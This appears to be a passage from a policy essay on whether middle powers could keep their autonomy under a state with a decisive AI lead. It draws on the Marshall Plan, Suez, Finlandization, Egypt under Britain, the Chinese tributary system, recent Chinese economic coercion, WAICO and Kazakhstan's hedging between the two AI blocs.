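Fear of the Soviet Union best explains the size of the programme. Communist parties were strong in France and Italy, and American officials thought poverty might bring them to power. Communists seized control of Czechoslovakia in February 1948, and weeks later Congress passed the plan by 69 to 17 in the Senate and 329 to 74 in the House. Crafts considers it inconceivable that Congress would have approved so much aid without the Cold War. After the Korean War began in 1950, the United States shifted its aid towards rearmament.

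The United States had already provided Europe with about $11 billion between July 1945 and the end of 1947, so fear of the Soviet Union does not fully explain American aid. But two thirds of that earlier aid was loans, and the rest was mainly relief supplies. The Soviet threat seems to have made the United States willing to give aid instead of lending it.

The United States also needed customers. In 1947 Europe's deficit in gold and dollars was over $8 billion, so without aid it would have had to buy much less from American farms and factories. Exporters and farmers supported the plan, as did the unions because of its shipping rules. Yet the administrators were doing more than looking for sales, since they also approved more than $167 million of steel mill projects in Europe that would compete with American mills.

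The plan's supporters had to win over the American public. In the autumn of 1947 only half of Americans had heard of the plan, and many of those who had were opposed. Cabinet members toured the country, and a committee of more than 300 prominent citizens lobbied for it. By December two thirds had heard of it and only 17% were against it. Even then, Congress approved the money one year at a time, so Europeans never had a guarantee of four years' aid. The annual decisions mostly went their way, but funds fell from $6.2 billion in the first 15 months to $2.3 billion in the third year, and the United States suspended aid to Britain in December 1950.

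Ikenberry's explanation, that the United States limited its own power so that others would accept its leadership, is most useful for the period after the Soviet Union collapsed. Many scholars expected American alliances to weaken then. *Institutions, Strategic Restraint, and the Persistence of American Postwar Order* (Ikenberry, 1998) argues that they lasted because the institutions built after 1945 still bound their members together and made American power less threatening. This period is the closest thing to a test of how the United States behaves without a serious rival.

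Schweller, in *The Problem of International Order Revisited*, is sceptical about such "binding institutions". The Iraq War gives his view some support. France and Germany opposed the 2003 invasion but could not stop it, despite belonging to NATO and holding seats on the UN Security Council. The institutions may have made the United States more willing to consult its allies, but could not force it to do what those allies wanted.

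In "Empire by Invitation?" (1986), the Norwegian historian Geir Lundestad gives the allies a larger role, arguing that Western European governments drew a somewhat reluctant United States into their affairs. Sixteen of them met in Paris within weeks of Marshall's speech and eventually asked for $19 billion. Ernest Bevin, the British Foreign Secretary, then pressed for the military alliance that became NATO. Lundestad acknowledges that the invitation alone was not enough, and that Washington accepted for its own reasons. The Europeans also wanted a distant power to protect them from the nearby Soviet Union. If the United States had no rival left, both sides would have less reason for such an arrangement.

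### The technology it would not share

The United States was much less generous with the atomic bomb. Aschenbrenner's model for a coalition of democracies is the Quebec Agreement of 1943. Under that agreement, Britain sent scientists to work on the American project, and each country promised not to use the bomb against a third country without the other's consent. In September 1944, President Roosevelt and Winston Churchill signed a note at Roosevelt's home in Hyde Park, promising that full cooperation would continue after Japan's defeat unless both governments agreed to end it.

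Less than two years later, the McMahon Act banned sharing information about atomic weapons with any foreign country. Roosevelt had died, American officials could not find their copy of the Hyde Park note, and most members of Congress did not know that the wartime agreements existed. Congress also had a real security concern, because in early 1946 a British physicist, Alan Nunn May, had confessed to passing atomic secrets to the Soviet Union.

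Britain had no way to enforce the promise. In January 1947 its ministers secretly decided to build their own bomb. Leading senators learned that year that Britain had a veto over American use of the bomb, and they did not want to support Marshall aid for Britain until it gave up the veto. Britain did so in January 1948 in return for a little technical information. In effect, the United States used economic aid to regain some of the control over the bomb that it had conceded during the war.

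Full cooperation returned only in July 1958. Britain had tested an atomic bomb in 1952 and a hydrogen bomb in 1957, and the launch of Sputnik had made allied science look more valuable. Congress changed the law to allow closer sharing with allies that had already made substantial progress of their own, which at the time meant Britain. For the previous 12 years, Britain had been unable to get the technology that mattered most to its security, even though it received more Marshall aid than any other country.

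### Pressure on an ally at Suez

In July 1956 Egypt nationalised the company that ran the Suez Canal, which British and French shareholders largely owned. Britain and France secretly arranged for Israel to invade Egypt, then attacked on the pretext of separating the two sides. Traders were selling pounds, and the Bank of England was using up its dollars to hold the exchange rate, losing about $280 million in November. Britain needed a loan from the International Monetary Fund, but President Eisenhower wanted the attack to stop, and the United States would not support a loan until Britain agreed to withdraw its troops. The United States also held back emergency oil supplies.

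Britain accepted a ceasefire at Suez on 6 November and announced its withdrawal in early December. A week later the IMF approved $1.3 billion in credit. The United States had forced its closest ally to abandon a war within weeks, mostly by declining to help. Britain concluded that it should stay close to Washington, while France sped up its work on nuclear weapons.

Many countries welcomed the American pressure over Suez because it ended an invasion, so the episode is poor evidence that a leading state will exploit its allies. It is better evidence of how exposed a dependent ally is. Britain had received billions of dollars in American grants only a few years earlier, but they did not protect it when it wanted something Washington opposed.

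### Which conditions would still hold

| Condition | United States after 1945 | Leader with a decisive AI advantage |
|---|---|---|
| A rival to contain | The Soviet Union | None that could resist it |
| Foreign markets | American exporters needed European customers | Useful at first, less so if automated industry creates its own demand |
| Foreign labour and troops | European workers and soldiers strengthened the West | Robots and autonomous weapons might replace them |
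| Cost of sharing | A little over 1% of output a year | Perhaps a smaller share of output, but sharing could spread dangerous abilities |
| Reversibility | Recipients kept the goods, machines and skills | The leader could end access to its models within hours |
| Recipients' ability to use the help | High, with skilled workers and competent governments | High in rich allied countries |

The strongest parallel with the Marshall Plan is that sharing would be affordable. The plan cost about as much as a rich country could pay without much hardship, and an AI leader might be far richer. Like postwar Europe, today's middle powers are also well placed to use what they receive, so sharing would be effective. But the United States was generous in 1948 mostly because it faced a Soviet threat and needed customers. It has similar reasons now, while it competes with China. A decisive AI lead would remove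 the threat from a rival and might also remove the need for customers.

The atomic precedent may be the closer one for frontier AI, because the same model can raise productivity and help attack another country's networks. Allies that received only money or older models might prosper and still be unable to resist the leader, much as Britain in 1956 had recovered from the war but could not defend the pound without American help.

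Marshall aid was also harder to reverse than access to an AI model. In 1951 the United States could stop paying for French power stations, but it couldn't take back the ones it had already paid for. Chips, data centres and trained engineers would be the nearest equivalents today, and middle powers would need to get them while the AI race was still close.

The best reason to expect a dominant state to show restraint when it has no rival is that American alliances survived the Soviet collapse in 1991. However, Russia still had thousands of nuclear weapons, and the United States still traded heavily with its allies. NATO was also more than 40 years old by then, with its own headquarters and a treaty that the Senate had approved, whereas Britain in 1946 was relying on a secret note that Congress had never seen.

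## Client states, protectorates and Finlandization as models of life under a dominant power

Britain gave way at Suez, but it still chose its own governments, wrote its own laws and ran its own armed forces. Many weaker countries have had much less freedom under a dominant power, even though they kept their own rulers and remained separate states in name. A decisive AI advantage could put middle powers in a position similar to that of these weaker countries.

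### Who decides what

The mildest form of subordination is a sphere of influence, in which a dominant state stops its neighbours from allying with its rivals but otherwise leaves them alone. Under Finlandization, the weaker state also avoids offending its stronger neighbour in foreign policy, but keeps its own political system. A client state depends on a patron that sets or limits its main policies, often by supporting local politicians who cooperate. A vassal ruler keeps his throne in return for tribute, troops and loyalty. In a protectorate, the protector takes over foreign policy and defence, and under annexation the weaker state ceases to exist.

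| Form | Foreign policy | Defence | Domestic law | Choice of leaders | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sphere of influence | Own, but no alliance with a rival power | Own, without a rival's bases | Own | Own | Mexico in the Cold War |
| Finlandization | Own, with deference to the neighbour | Own | Own, with some self-censorship | Own, but the neighbour's views carry weight | Finland, 1948–1991 |
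| Client state | Set or limited by the patron | Relies on the patron's arms or troops | Mostly own | Leaders need the patron's support | South Vietnam |
| Vassalage | The overlord's | Owes the overlord troops or tribute | Own | Local ruler whom the overlord confirms | Wallachia under the Ottomans |
| Protectorate | The protector's | The protector's | Local, often with foreign advisers | Local ruler whom the protector can remove | Egypt under Britain |
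| Annexation | The dominant state's | The dominant state's | The dominant state's | The dominant state's | Hawaii after 1898 |

David Lake's *Regional hierarchy* (2009) treats several of these forms as points on one scale. No government stands above all states, but one state can still have authority over another if the other accepts its right to give certain orders. The more matters these orders cover, the stronger the hierarchy. For example, a state might accept that it can't ally with a rival power but refuse an order to join a war.

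Lake explains this authority as an exchange in which the dominant state provides order, including safety from attack and secure property, and the subordinate state obeys. He finds that subordinate states trade more, especially with others under the same leader, and spend a smaller share of GDP on defence. The dominant state is also more likely to help them in a crisis, and they are more likely to follow it into war. Nearly all of Latin America followed the United States into both world wars, though many of these countries contributed little or nothing. The statistical patterns Lake finds may partly reflect which countries accept a leader, rather than the effects of accepting one.

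Lake expects subordinate states to stop accepting a dominant state's authority if it stops protecting them. That threat matters only if the dominant state needs their consent, and a state with a decisive AI advantage might not need it.

### Finland after 1948

Finland fought the Soviet Union twice in the Second World War. It lost a tenth of its territory and paid heavy reparations, but it avoided occupation. In April 1948 the two countries signed a Treaty of Friendship, Cooperation and Mutual Assistance. It obliged Finland to fight if Germany or a German ally attacked Finland, or attacked the Soviet Union through Finnish territory. Unlike Soviet treaties with Eastern Europe, it required Finland to fight only within its own borders, and Soviet troops could come to help only after the two governments had consulted (Aunesluoma and Rainio-Niemi, *Neutrality as Identity?*, 2016).

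Finnish negotiators also added a sentence recognising their country's wish to stay out of conflicts between the great powers. Holmila and Ahonen, in *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly*, think Finland could bargain this way only because it had fought so well during the war.

Ten years after the treaty, Soviet pressure helped bring down a Finnish government, although the treaty did not let Moscow choose Finland's governments. In the 1958 election, a Communist-led alliance became the largest group in parliament, with 50 of the 200 seats, but the Social Democrat Karl-August Fagerholm formed a coalition without it. The Soviet Union, which also disliked some of his ministers, recalled its ambassador and stalled trade talks. According to the CIA's *Soviet Pressure on Finland* (1958), about 30% of Finnish trade was with the Soviet bloc, and unemployment was already rising.

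The United States offered Finland a loan and suggested that more would follow if the pressure became critical. The Operations Coordinating Board (1959), which coordinated American foreign policy, reported that the offer did not change President Urho Kekkonen's mind. Ministers from his Agrarian party left the coalition, and Fagerholm resigned in December. An Agrarian cabinet, still without Communists, took office in January. Kekkonen met the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev in Leningrad that month, and relations recovered.

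American diplomats in Helsinki blamed Finnish rivalries more than Soviet pressure. The State Department's *Despatch From the Embassy in Finland to the Department of State* describes a growing habit of "anticipatory appeasement" and warns that future Soviet interference could be just as effective but less visible to outsiders. Kekkonen himself had disliked the cabinet. His predecessor, Juho Kusti Paasikivi, had kept a Social Democratic government in office from 1949 to 1951 despite constant Soviet criticism, so Finland could perhaps have held out in 1958.

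Lake's *Indirect Rule* describes how a dominant state can govern a weaker country by supporting a group inside it that adopts the policies the dominant state wants. Finland's president Urho Kekkonen partly fits this description. In October 1961, during a crisis over Berlin, the Soviet Union proposed military consultations under its 1948 treaty with Finland. Kekkonen travelled to Novosibirsk and persuaded Khrushchev to postpone them. His main opponent in the coming presidential election withdrew, and Kekkonen won easily. Some historians think he arranged the Soviet request to show that only he could handle Moscow, while others reject this. He remained president until 1982, helped by a 1973 law that gave him another term without an election.

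Finns also limited what they said. Their government stayed officially silent when the Soviet Union invaded Hungary, Czechoslovakia and Afghanistan. In the 1970s a leading Helsinki publisher decided not to print Alexander Solzhenitsyn's *The Gulag Archipelago*, and the Soviet attack on Finland in 1939 became taboo. In the early postwar years, Swiss correspondents had noticed strong self-censorship about foreign affairs but no censorship of domestic politics, according to the Estonian think tank ICDS (2015). By the 1970s deference had spread to domestic politics, and Kekkonen's supporters often called his critics fascists. Salminen's *The Silent Estate?*, a study of the Finnish press, partly defends the self-censorship on the grounds that many editors thought it would preserve press freedom.

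Finland kept competitive parliamentary elections, private business and an army that refused joint exercises with the Soviet Union in 1974 and 1978. It also became rich. Hjerppe's *An Economic History of Finland* reports that output per person grew by 4.3% a year from 1950 to 1973, or about 2.6-fold in total, although Finland had turned down Marshall aid. By the late 1980s it had caught up with Sweden. Trade with the Soviet Union helped, and at its peak made up over a quarter of Finnish exports, according to Pekka Sutela's *Finnish trade with the USSR* (2005). The collapse of this trade in the early 1990s contributed to a slump in which output fell by more than 10% in three years.

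Holmila and Ahonen argue that Finland could have deferred less, since the Soviet Union backed down when Finns set limits. *Finlandization*, published by Sweden's academy of war sciences (KKrVA), describes a harsher view, in which politicians flattered Moscow to stay in power. Nobody can know how Moscow would have reacted to more defiance, and Finnish leaders had good reason to be cautious. The Soviet Union did not accept Finland's neutrality without reservations until 1989.

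### Egypt and the Pacific islands

Egypt did much worse under Britain. British troops occupied the country in 1882, after a nationalist revolt alarmed foreign creditors and raised fears for the Suez Canal. Britain said dozens of times that the occupation was temporary, but its last troops did not leave until 1956. Egypt kept its own ruler and ministers, but in 1884 the British government made clear that ministers had to follow its advice or leave office.

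British officials stabilised Egypt's finances and improved irrigation, which helped cotton exports. They also put payments to European creditors first and spent very little on schools. In late 1914, shortly before declaring a formal protectorate, Britain promised to fight the First World War without calling on Egyptians for help. It later took hundreds of thousands of them as labourers, many by force. Hundreds of people died when Britain put down an uprising in 1919. In 1922 Britain declared Egypt independent but kept control of the country's defence. In 1942 British tanks surrounded King Farouk's palace until he appointed the prime minister Britain wanted.

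The Marshall Islands, Micronesia and Palau have a much better arrangement with the United States, called free association. They govern themselves, conduct their own diplomacy and belong to the United Nations. The United States controls their defence and can keep other countries' forces out. In return, it gives them aid and lets their citizens live and work in America without a visa. In 2024 Congress approved $7.1 billion over 20 years, roughly $2,000 a year for each resident. Giving Japan the same amount per person would cost about $250 billion a year.

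The islands' aid does not seem to depend only on American rivalry with China. In 2003, when China had much less influence in the Pacific, the United States promised the Marshall Islands and Micronesia about $3.5 billion over 20 years. Adjusted for inflation, that is close to the $5.6 billion it promised them in 2024. A dominant state may therefore keep paying when it has no strong competitor, at least if the cost is small and the territory is useful. The Marshall Islands, for example, host an important American missile test range.

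Free association has drawbacks too. Each country can legally leave, but leaving is difficult for a government that relies on American aid, and some of the military terms would continue afterward. The United States exploded 67 nuclear weapons in the Marshall Islands between 1946 and 1958, while it administered them, and most of the compensation a tribunal later awarded remains unpaid.

### What AI would change

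Weak states have often kept some freedom because direct rule was expensive, the dominant power knew too little about what they were doing, and they could turn to a rival for help. AI could weaken all three protections.

In the early twentieth century, Britain had only about 1,000 senior civil servants for some 300 million people in India, so it had to rely on local princes and clerks. AI could do much of the work of tax officials, translators and police analysts, and the dominant state could copy it cheaply, though this wouldn't necessarily lead to annexation.

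Suppose a dominant state would spend $100 billion a year to rule a country directly. Supervising a local government would cost it $50 billion, including $30 billion lost because local officials quietly evade its orders. If AI cuts all these costs by 90%, supervision still costs half as much as direct rule, so the country keeps its government and flag. But its officials can now evade much less, and the losses from evasion fall from $30 billion to $3 billion. Much of a client state's real freedom may lie in such evasion, so it could lose that freedom without any change in its legal status.

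Finland benefited from keeping secrets. Lauri Sutela, who led its armed forces in the 1970s, sometimes hid information even from President Kekkonen, fearing he would give in to Soviet pressure. Such secrecy would be much harder in a country whose ministries did most of their work with the dominant state's AI. Running open-weight models on its own computers would give a government more privacy, though those models might be less capable.

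A rival patron can protect a weak state without doing much. In 1958 the CIA expected Moscow only to harass Finland, partly because Finland might ask the West for help and a serious quarrel would hurt Soviet prestige in neutral countries. If one state gained a decisive AI advantage, no rival would be strong enough to offer this protection.

Devereaux explains in *The Status Quo Coalition* that once a coalition against the strongest power has failed, each state usually has an interest in supporting the winner in the hope of keeping some autonomy as a client. This happened in Italy after Rome defeated the coalitions against it in the early third century BC. Clients can change sides quickly if their patron weakens, as Assyria's did in the late seventh century BC. A patron with cheap AI surveillance might discover plans to defect before its clients could act together.

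Middle powers could keep some protection if the leading state still needed their skilled workers. AI may be better at identifying protesters than at making unwilling engineers work carefully, so the leading state would have a reason to keep those workers content. How much it interfered would also depend on its aims. The Soviet Union mainly wanted to prevent an attack through Finland, and Finland could offer that assurance without giving up elections. If the leading state only wanted to stop others from building rival AI systems, it might inspect their data centres and leave their parliaments alone, but it would have to interfere much more if it wanted control of ASML or TSMC.

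### What "vassal" means in the AI debate

Winter-Levy and Leicht (2026) warn in *The AI Divide* that AI could leave much of the world in "technological vassalage", in which Washington or Beijing could cut off countries such as France, India and the United Kingdom from the best AI at will. These countries would have little influence over the technology, and would suffer AI-related crime and job losses whether or not they shared its benefits.

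This is milder than historical vassalage, since it involves no tribute, troops or foreign approval of rulers. It is closer to dependence, which would become a client relationship if the leader used access to AI to dictate policy. Winter-Levy and Leicht note that losing access would do limited damage today because few hospitals, power grids or armed forces need frontier AI to function, but they expect the danger to grow as countries use it more. Amadori and co-authors use the term "Vassal's Wager" for a country's choice to ally with one superpower, gambling that it will win and then respect its partners' sovereignty.

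### Whether such a status could be acceptable

Finland and the Pacific islands show that people can live well in countries with limited sovereignty. Such countries also have more money for other purposes because, as Lake found, they spend less on defence. A position like Finland's could be a reasonable choice for a country whose alternative was war or exclusion from advanced AI. Finland's position also proved temporary, as the country joined the EU in 1995 and NATO in 2023.

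The objection to these arrangements is that the dominant state can change the terms whenever it likes. The philosopher Philip Pettit argues that a slave with a kind master is still unfree, because the master could become cruel at any time and the slave has to keep pleasing him. Finnish self-censorship was a response to this kind of power, and Moscow often got what it wanted without asking. Deference can also become a habit. Holmila and Ahonen found that Finns who grew up after the war were more willing to accept the Soviet version of history than those who had fought in it.

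Finland's experience is therefore a better argument for accepting limits while two superpowers still compete than after one has won. Finland regained its full freedom when the Soviet Union collapsed, but a state with a decisive AI advantage might not collapse. Without a rival to restrain that state, its clients would have little protection against being treated as Egypt was.

A country with no better option could still follow Paasikivi's example instead of Kekkonen's. Paasikivi accepted that Finland had to respect Soviet security interests, but he did not expect every Finn to agree with him, and he did not let Moscow choose his ministers.

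## Asia under a Chinese-led AI order

With a decisive AI advantage, China could stop the United States from protecting Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. Vietnam and India, which have no American guarantee, could no longer play one superpower off against the other. What China would then ask of each country is harder to predict. People often guess how a dominant China would treat Asia from the history of Korea and Vietnam, which deferred to it for centuries.

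### The tributary system

Under the Ming and Qing dynasties, which ruled China from 1368 to 1912, neighbouring rulers sent envoys to the Chinese capital with gifts, called tribute. The envoys knelt three times before the emperor and touched their heads to the ground nine times. In return, the emperor recognised their ruler as a king, which was called investiture, and sent him a seal and a Chinese calendar for dating his documents. The emperor also gave presents, often worth more than the tribute, and allowed merchants who came with the envoys to trade. Korea usually sent several missions a year and Vietnam one every few years.

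A king who sent tribute to China governed largely as he liked. China did not normally choose him, write his laws or keep troops in his country. Vietnamese rulers called themselves emperors at home and kings in their letters to Beijing. Japan sent tribute for part of the fifteenth and sixteenth centuries but mostly stayed outside the tribute system.

The standard account, set out by the historian John King Fairbank in *The Chinese World Order* (1968), describes a hierarchy with China at the centre and other peoples ranked by their cultural and geographic closeness to it. In his view, the emperor wanted prestige, which supported his claim to rule, while foreigners mainly wanted trade.

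David Kang argues in *East Asia Before the West* (2010) that this hierarchy kept the peace. He counts only two wars among China, Korea, Vietnam and Japan between 1368 and 1841: China's occupation of Vietnam from 1407 to 1428 and Japan's invasion of Korea in the 1590s. European states fought one another frequently over the same period. Kang thinks the four Asian countries had little reason to fight over rank because they shared Confucian ideas and agreed on who ranked where.

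Critics think this account is too simple. The historian Peter Perdue argues that there was no single system, because the Qing dealt with Mongols, Russians and Koreans in different ways. Kang's count also leaves out China's wars in Inner Asia, where Qing armies destroyed the Zunghar Mongols in the 1750s. In *Harmony and War* (2011), Yuan-kang Wang finds that Ming China attacked when it was strong and became defensive when it was weak, much like other great powers.

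Even in Korea and Vietnam the record is mixed. The Manchus, who founded the Qing dynasty, invaded Korea in 1636, made its king kneel before their ruler and took his sons as hostages. In 1788 a Qing army occupied what is now Hanoi to restore a deposed emperor, and the Vietnamese drove it out within weeks. The victorious Vietnamese ruler then apologised and asked the Qing emperor to formally recognise him as king, which the emperor did. Vietnam had also resumed sending tribute after expelling the Ming in the 1420s. It kept its autonomy by making conquest difficult and then offering China a respectable way to stop trying, but a decisive AI advantage could make conquest much easier.

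Korea lost much of its freedom in the 1880s, when China feared that Japan or Russia would take the country. China sent troops, abducted the king's father and ran a new telegraph line to Seoul. Korea is a partial exception to the idea that a rival protects weak states, because the rivals made China interfere more. If a decisive AI advantage left China with no rivals to fear, it might allow its neighbours more freedom in some matters.

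### Deference in exchange for autonomy

*China and Vietnam* (2006), by the political scientist Brantly Womack, offers a theory of why unequal relationships often last, which begins with the difference in what each side has at stake. By Vietnam's count, trade between the two countries was worth about $205 billion in 2024, over 40% of Vietnam's GDP but only about 1% of China's. Vietnamese leaders therefore watch every shift in Chinese policy, while Chinese leaders mostly think about Vietnam when something goes wrong. The smaller side may mistake carelessness for a plot, and the larger may then mistake its neighbour's alarm for hostility and push harder.

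Womack thinks the relationship between a larger and a smaller state is stable when the two exchange assurances. The smaller state shows deference by accepting the difference in power and not helping anyone challenge it. The larger state recognises the smaller one's autonomy, including its borders and its right to govern itself. Deference doesn't require full obedience. Vietnam, for example, disputes islands with China but rules out military alliances and foreign bases. In 2010 the Chinese foreign minister, Yang Jiechi, told South-East Asian governments that "China is a big country and other countries are small countries". The remark caused offence because Yang was demanding deference without recognising their autonomy.

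The exchange works because the larger side usually loses more than it gains by using force. In 1979 China invaded Vietnam to punish it for overthrowing the Khmer Rouge government in Cambodia. Chinese troops left within a month, and Vietnam stayed in Cambodia for another ten years. A decisive AI advantage would weaken this part of the theory, because China might be able to disable a neighbour's forces without a long war. Closer AI surveillance might prevent some misunderstandings, but Vietnam would no longer benefit from Beijing's inattention.

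### Economic pressure since 2016

In July 2016 South Korea agreed to host THAAD, an American missile-defence system whose radar, China said, could reach deep into Chinese territory. China stopped group tours, restricted Korean entertainment and closed most of the Chinese supermarkets owned by Lotte, the company that had provided the site. The number of Chinese visitors to South Korea fell from about 8 million in 2016 to 4 million in 2017. China never admitted to imposing sanctions. Relations improved in October 2017, when South Korea said it was not considering more THAAD batteries and would not join an American missile-defence network or form a military alliance with the United States and Japan. This is close to Womack's exchange, since South Korea gave reassurance about the future but kept the original battery.

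Australia made no major concessions under Chinese trade pressure. After Australia called in April 2020 for an inquiry into the origins of Covid-19, China put tariffs of about 80% on Australian barley and up to 218% on its wine, and stopped buying most of its coal. That November the Chinese embassy gave journalists a list of 14 grievances, which included critical news coverage and a think tank's research. Australian exporters found other buyers for much of their coal and barley, and China kept buying the iron ore it needed. China lifted the barley tariffs in 2023 and the wine tariffs in 2024.

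China put economic pressure on Japan in November 2025, after Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi said that a Chinese attack on Taiwan could threaten Japan's survival, a legal ground for using Japan's armed forces. China advised its citizens not to travel to Japan and halted seafood imports. In January 2026 it banned exports of goods with both civilian and military uses to Japanese military users. Takaichi did not withdraw her remark.

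In all three cases China tried to change a country's foreign and security policy but not its government, which fits the more reassuring reading of the tributary system. The Australian list suggests that China might also want to limit what people in other countries say at home. China spared Korean chips and Australian iron ore because its own factories needed them. Its targets could resist partly because they had other customers and American protection, and a decisive AI advantage might remove both.

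A newer method is closer to the American use of chokepoints. In October 2025 China announced that foreign companies would need its permission to export many products containing even small amounts of Chinese rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets and electronics. The rules would have applied even to countries that had no dispute with China, but China suspended them for a year after a deal with Washington.

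### What China offers now

China's main offer is cheap AI. Alicia García Herrero, one of the experts consulted for CEIAS's *China’s World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), thinks Beijing wants open-weight models to become the world's default, particularly in poorer countries where price matters more than small differences in benchmark scores. But she sees a commercial weakness in this approach, because a company can't charge much for a model that anyone can download, so Chinese developers may lack the money to keep up.

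The second offer is a new international body based in Shanghai, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Representatives of 29 countries signed its founding agreement on 16 July 2026. It aims to promote cooperation on AI and its governance "for the benefit of all humanity", according to *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment of the World Artificial* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026). The founders included Russia, Brazil, Pakistan and Indonesia. Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) records eight more signatures on 30 and 31 July, including those of Vietnam, Brunei and Iran. Cao and Sun (2026) reported in *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织* that WAICO had 38 founding members by November.

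Most of the richer middle powers have stayed out of WAICO. Hárs (2026), in *WAICO emerges*, lists Japan, South Korea, Australia and every EU member as absent in July, along with India, Thailand, Singapore and the Philippines. Hárs speculates that India stayed out because it objected to Pakistan's membership, and the Philippines because of its maritime dispute with China. In October, Singapore said it was considering joining.

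The organisation has modest formal powers. According to the legal scholar Magliveras (2026), it covers only civilian AI. It is supposed to train people, coordinate rules and technical standards, support open-source development, and match countries that need AI with countries that supply it. None of these functions obliges China to provide a model or chips, or would restrain a Chinese military lead.

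The World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization's council, which includes all members, decides by consensus or, if that fails, by a two-thirds majority of those present and voting. Two thirds of the members must attend, so with 38 members, 26 would have to be present, and 18 votes would be enough if nobody abstained. China has no veto, though as host and founder it will probably have the most influence. The agreement takes effect after only three ratifications. China was the first to ratify it, and Beijing Daily's *全国人民代表大会常务委员会关于批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》的决定* (2026) gives the date as 6 November. If only three countries ratified, two could make decisions for the whole organisation.

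China's leader, Xi Jinping, says AI should be a symphony of international cooperation and not a solo performance by one country. His most concrete pledge reported in China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) is 5,000 AI training places for developing countries over five years. That is 1,000 places a year, or about 27 a year for each of the governing body's other 37 members if no other countries took part.

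Outsiders disagree about what WAICO is for. In the CEIAS collection, Michael Caster of the human-rights group ARTICLE 19 expects it to make state control of information seem normal, and members could then promote such control in other forums. Veronika Blablová sees it mostly as a new label for projects China already runs with individual countries. She also thinks that it could encourage better safety testing of Chinese models, and that China may look like the steadier partner after Washington's abrupt policy changes.

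### Kazakhstan joins both sides

Kazakhstan joined the American-led Pax Silica on 25 June 2026 and signed the Chinese-led WAICO agreement three weeks later. RUSI's *Why Kazakhstan Joined Both the American and Chinese AI Initiatives* reported in October that Kazakhstan was the only country in both. The country has minerals and cheap electricity to offer, and wants to rely less on oil, which makes up about half of its exports.

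The United States supplies the parts of Kazakhstan's AI that are hardest to replace. Both of the country's national supercomputers use Nvidia chips, and the wait for an American export licence delayed the first. A planned $10 billion data-centre project would add 100,000 more processors. The two main Kazakh-language models build on open weights from the American company Meta. China, a neighbour and one of Kazakhstan's largest trading partners, also supplies some technology. AsiaOne's *As the US and China form AI blocs, countries are increasingly torn* (2026) puts Chinese direct investment in Kazakhstan at a record $2.8 billion in 2025.

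Kazakhstan also gained status. At the Shanghai conference, President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev sat beside Xi and spoke second, ahead of two prime ministers and the UN Secretary-General. He opened his speech in Mandarin. The ceremony resembles the exchange of deference and recognition that Womack describes, although Kazakhstan had promised its minerals to the other side weeks earlier.

The United States soon objected to its partners joining competing AI initiatives. *Kazakhstan Navigates Rival U.S. and China AI Frameworks* (Haidar, 2026) describes a draft State Department letter warning 35 partner governments against this. In October the department said publicly that countries that joined such initiatives in a substantial way could not be trusted partners in Pax Silica. If the department enforced this, Kazakhstan could lose the chips it has on order but would keep the chips already installed and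 the models it has downloaded. If Kazakhstan left WAICO, it would lose few training places but would offend China. Delaying ratification would do less damage, since signing alone doesn't make Kazakhstan a full member.

Kyle Chan of Brookings thinks the rivalry gives power to such "swing countries". They keep that power only while both sides compete for their support. From 1609 the Ryukyu kingdom, now Okinawa, paid tribute to China while a Japanese domain controlled it behind the scenes. This lasted for more than two centuries because both patrons tolerated it, but Japan annexed the islands in 1879, when China was too weak to prevent it.

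### Taiwan

Taiwan is a separate case because China claims it as its own territory. The Qing governed much of the island from 1683 until ceding it to Japan in 1895, and it was never a tributary state. Beijing says it prefers peaceful unification and would let Taiwan keep its social system, but it refuses to rule out force. Its 2022 policy paper dropped an earlier promise not to send troops or officials to the island. More than 80% of Taiwanese regularly reject China's formula, "one country, two systems", and many point to Hong Kong, where Beijing imposed a national security law in 2020.

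Deference could win Taiwan better terms, but not recognition of a separate government, which China refuses. A decisive AI lead might make it unnecessary for China to invade. Taiwan imports nearly all its energy and stores less than two weeks' supply of natural gas, so a blockade that the United States could not break would force Taiwan to negotiate quickly. Taiwan could bargain with its chip plants and engineers until China no longer needed them.

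### How a Chinese lead might differ from an American one

The table gives rough judgements about what China might want from the other countries.

| Country | Position in 2026 | Likely early demand | What might limit the pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | US ally, outside WAICO | Limits on American bases and no role in defending Taiwan | Materials and machinery that China still needs |
| South Korea | US ally, outside WAICO | Removal of missile defences and secure supplies of memory chips | Its chip industry |
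| Vietnam | No alliances, signed WAICO | Acceptance of Chinese claims at sea | A record of costly resistance, followed by deference |
| Rest of South-East Asia | Divided, with the Philippines a US ally | Chinese claims at sea, or use of Chinese AI and standards | Minerals and joint bargaining |
| India | Nuclear-armed, outside WAICO | Concessions on the Himalayan border | Nuclear weapons and size |

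The clearest difference from an American-led order is geography. China disputes territory with India, Japan, Vietnam, the Philippines and others, while the United States claims no land in Asia. A Chinese lead would therefore threaten these countries' borders as well as their policies. Countries near the United States might reasonably fear an American lead more.

A second difference is that American companies can argue with their government in public and in court, as Anthropic has. Chinese companies have far less freedom to do so, and a 2017 law requires them to support intelligence work. The difference may be smaller in practice, since Anthropic still obeyed the June order on the day it arrived.

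Chinese models could also spread Chinese limits on speech. In a 2025 test, a US government body found that models from DeepSeek repeated misleading official Chinese narratives about four times as often as American models did. Users can retrain an open model to remove many of these limits, but many won't. Authoritarian governments might see the limits as an advantage.

It is much less certain that a dominant China would keep sharing its models. Open weights suit a country that is behind, because they win users and cut its rival's profits. Once ahead, China would have the same reasons as the United States to keep its best systems at home. Haidar reports that Beijing is already considering limits on foreign access to some leading models. Chinese leaders often promise never to seek hegemony, but that promise has the same commitment problem as any American one.

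China also has no modern record comparable to that of the United States with rich democratic allies after 1945. Its only formal defence treaty is with North Korea, which it has supplied for decades without choosing the country's leaders or stopping it from building nuclear weapons. But China sent those supplies partly to keep American troops away from its border, and that reason would disappear if the United States were no longer a threat.

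## Exposure to catastrophic risk from another country's AI

A country can suffer from foreign AI even if the leading state never threatens it or cuts off its access. If an American or Chinese model helped terrorists create a deadly virus, people would die in countries that had no part in building the model and no power to regulate it. Economists call this kind of harm to outsiders an externality. Another example is smoke from a factory, which harms neighbours who get no share of the profits.

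### Misuse, loss of control and war

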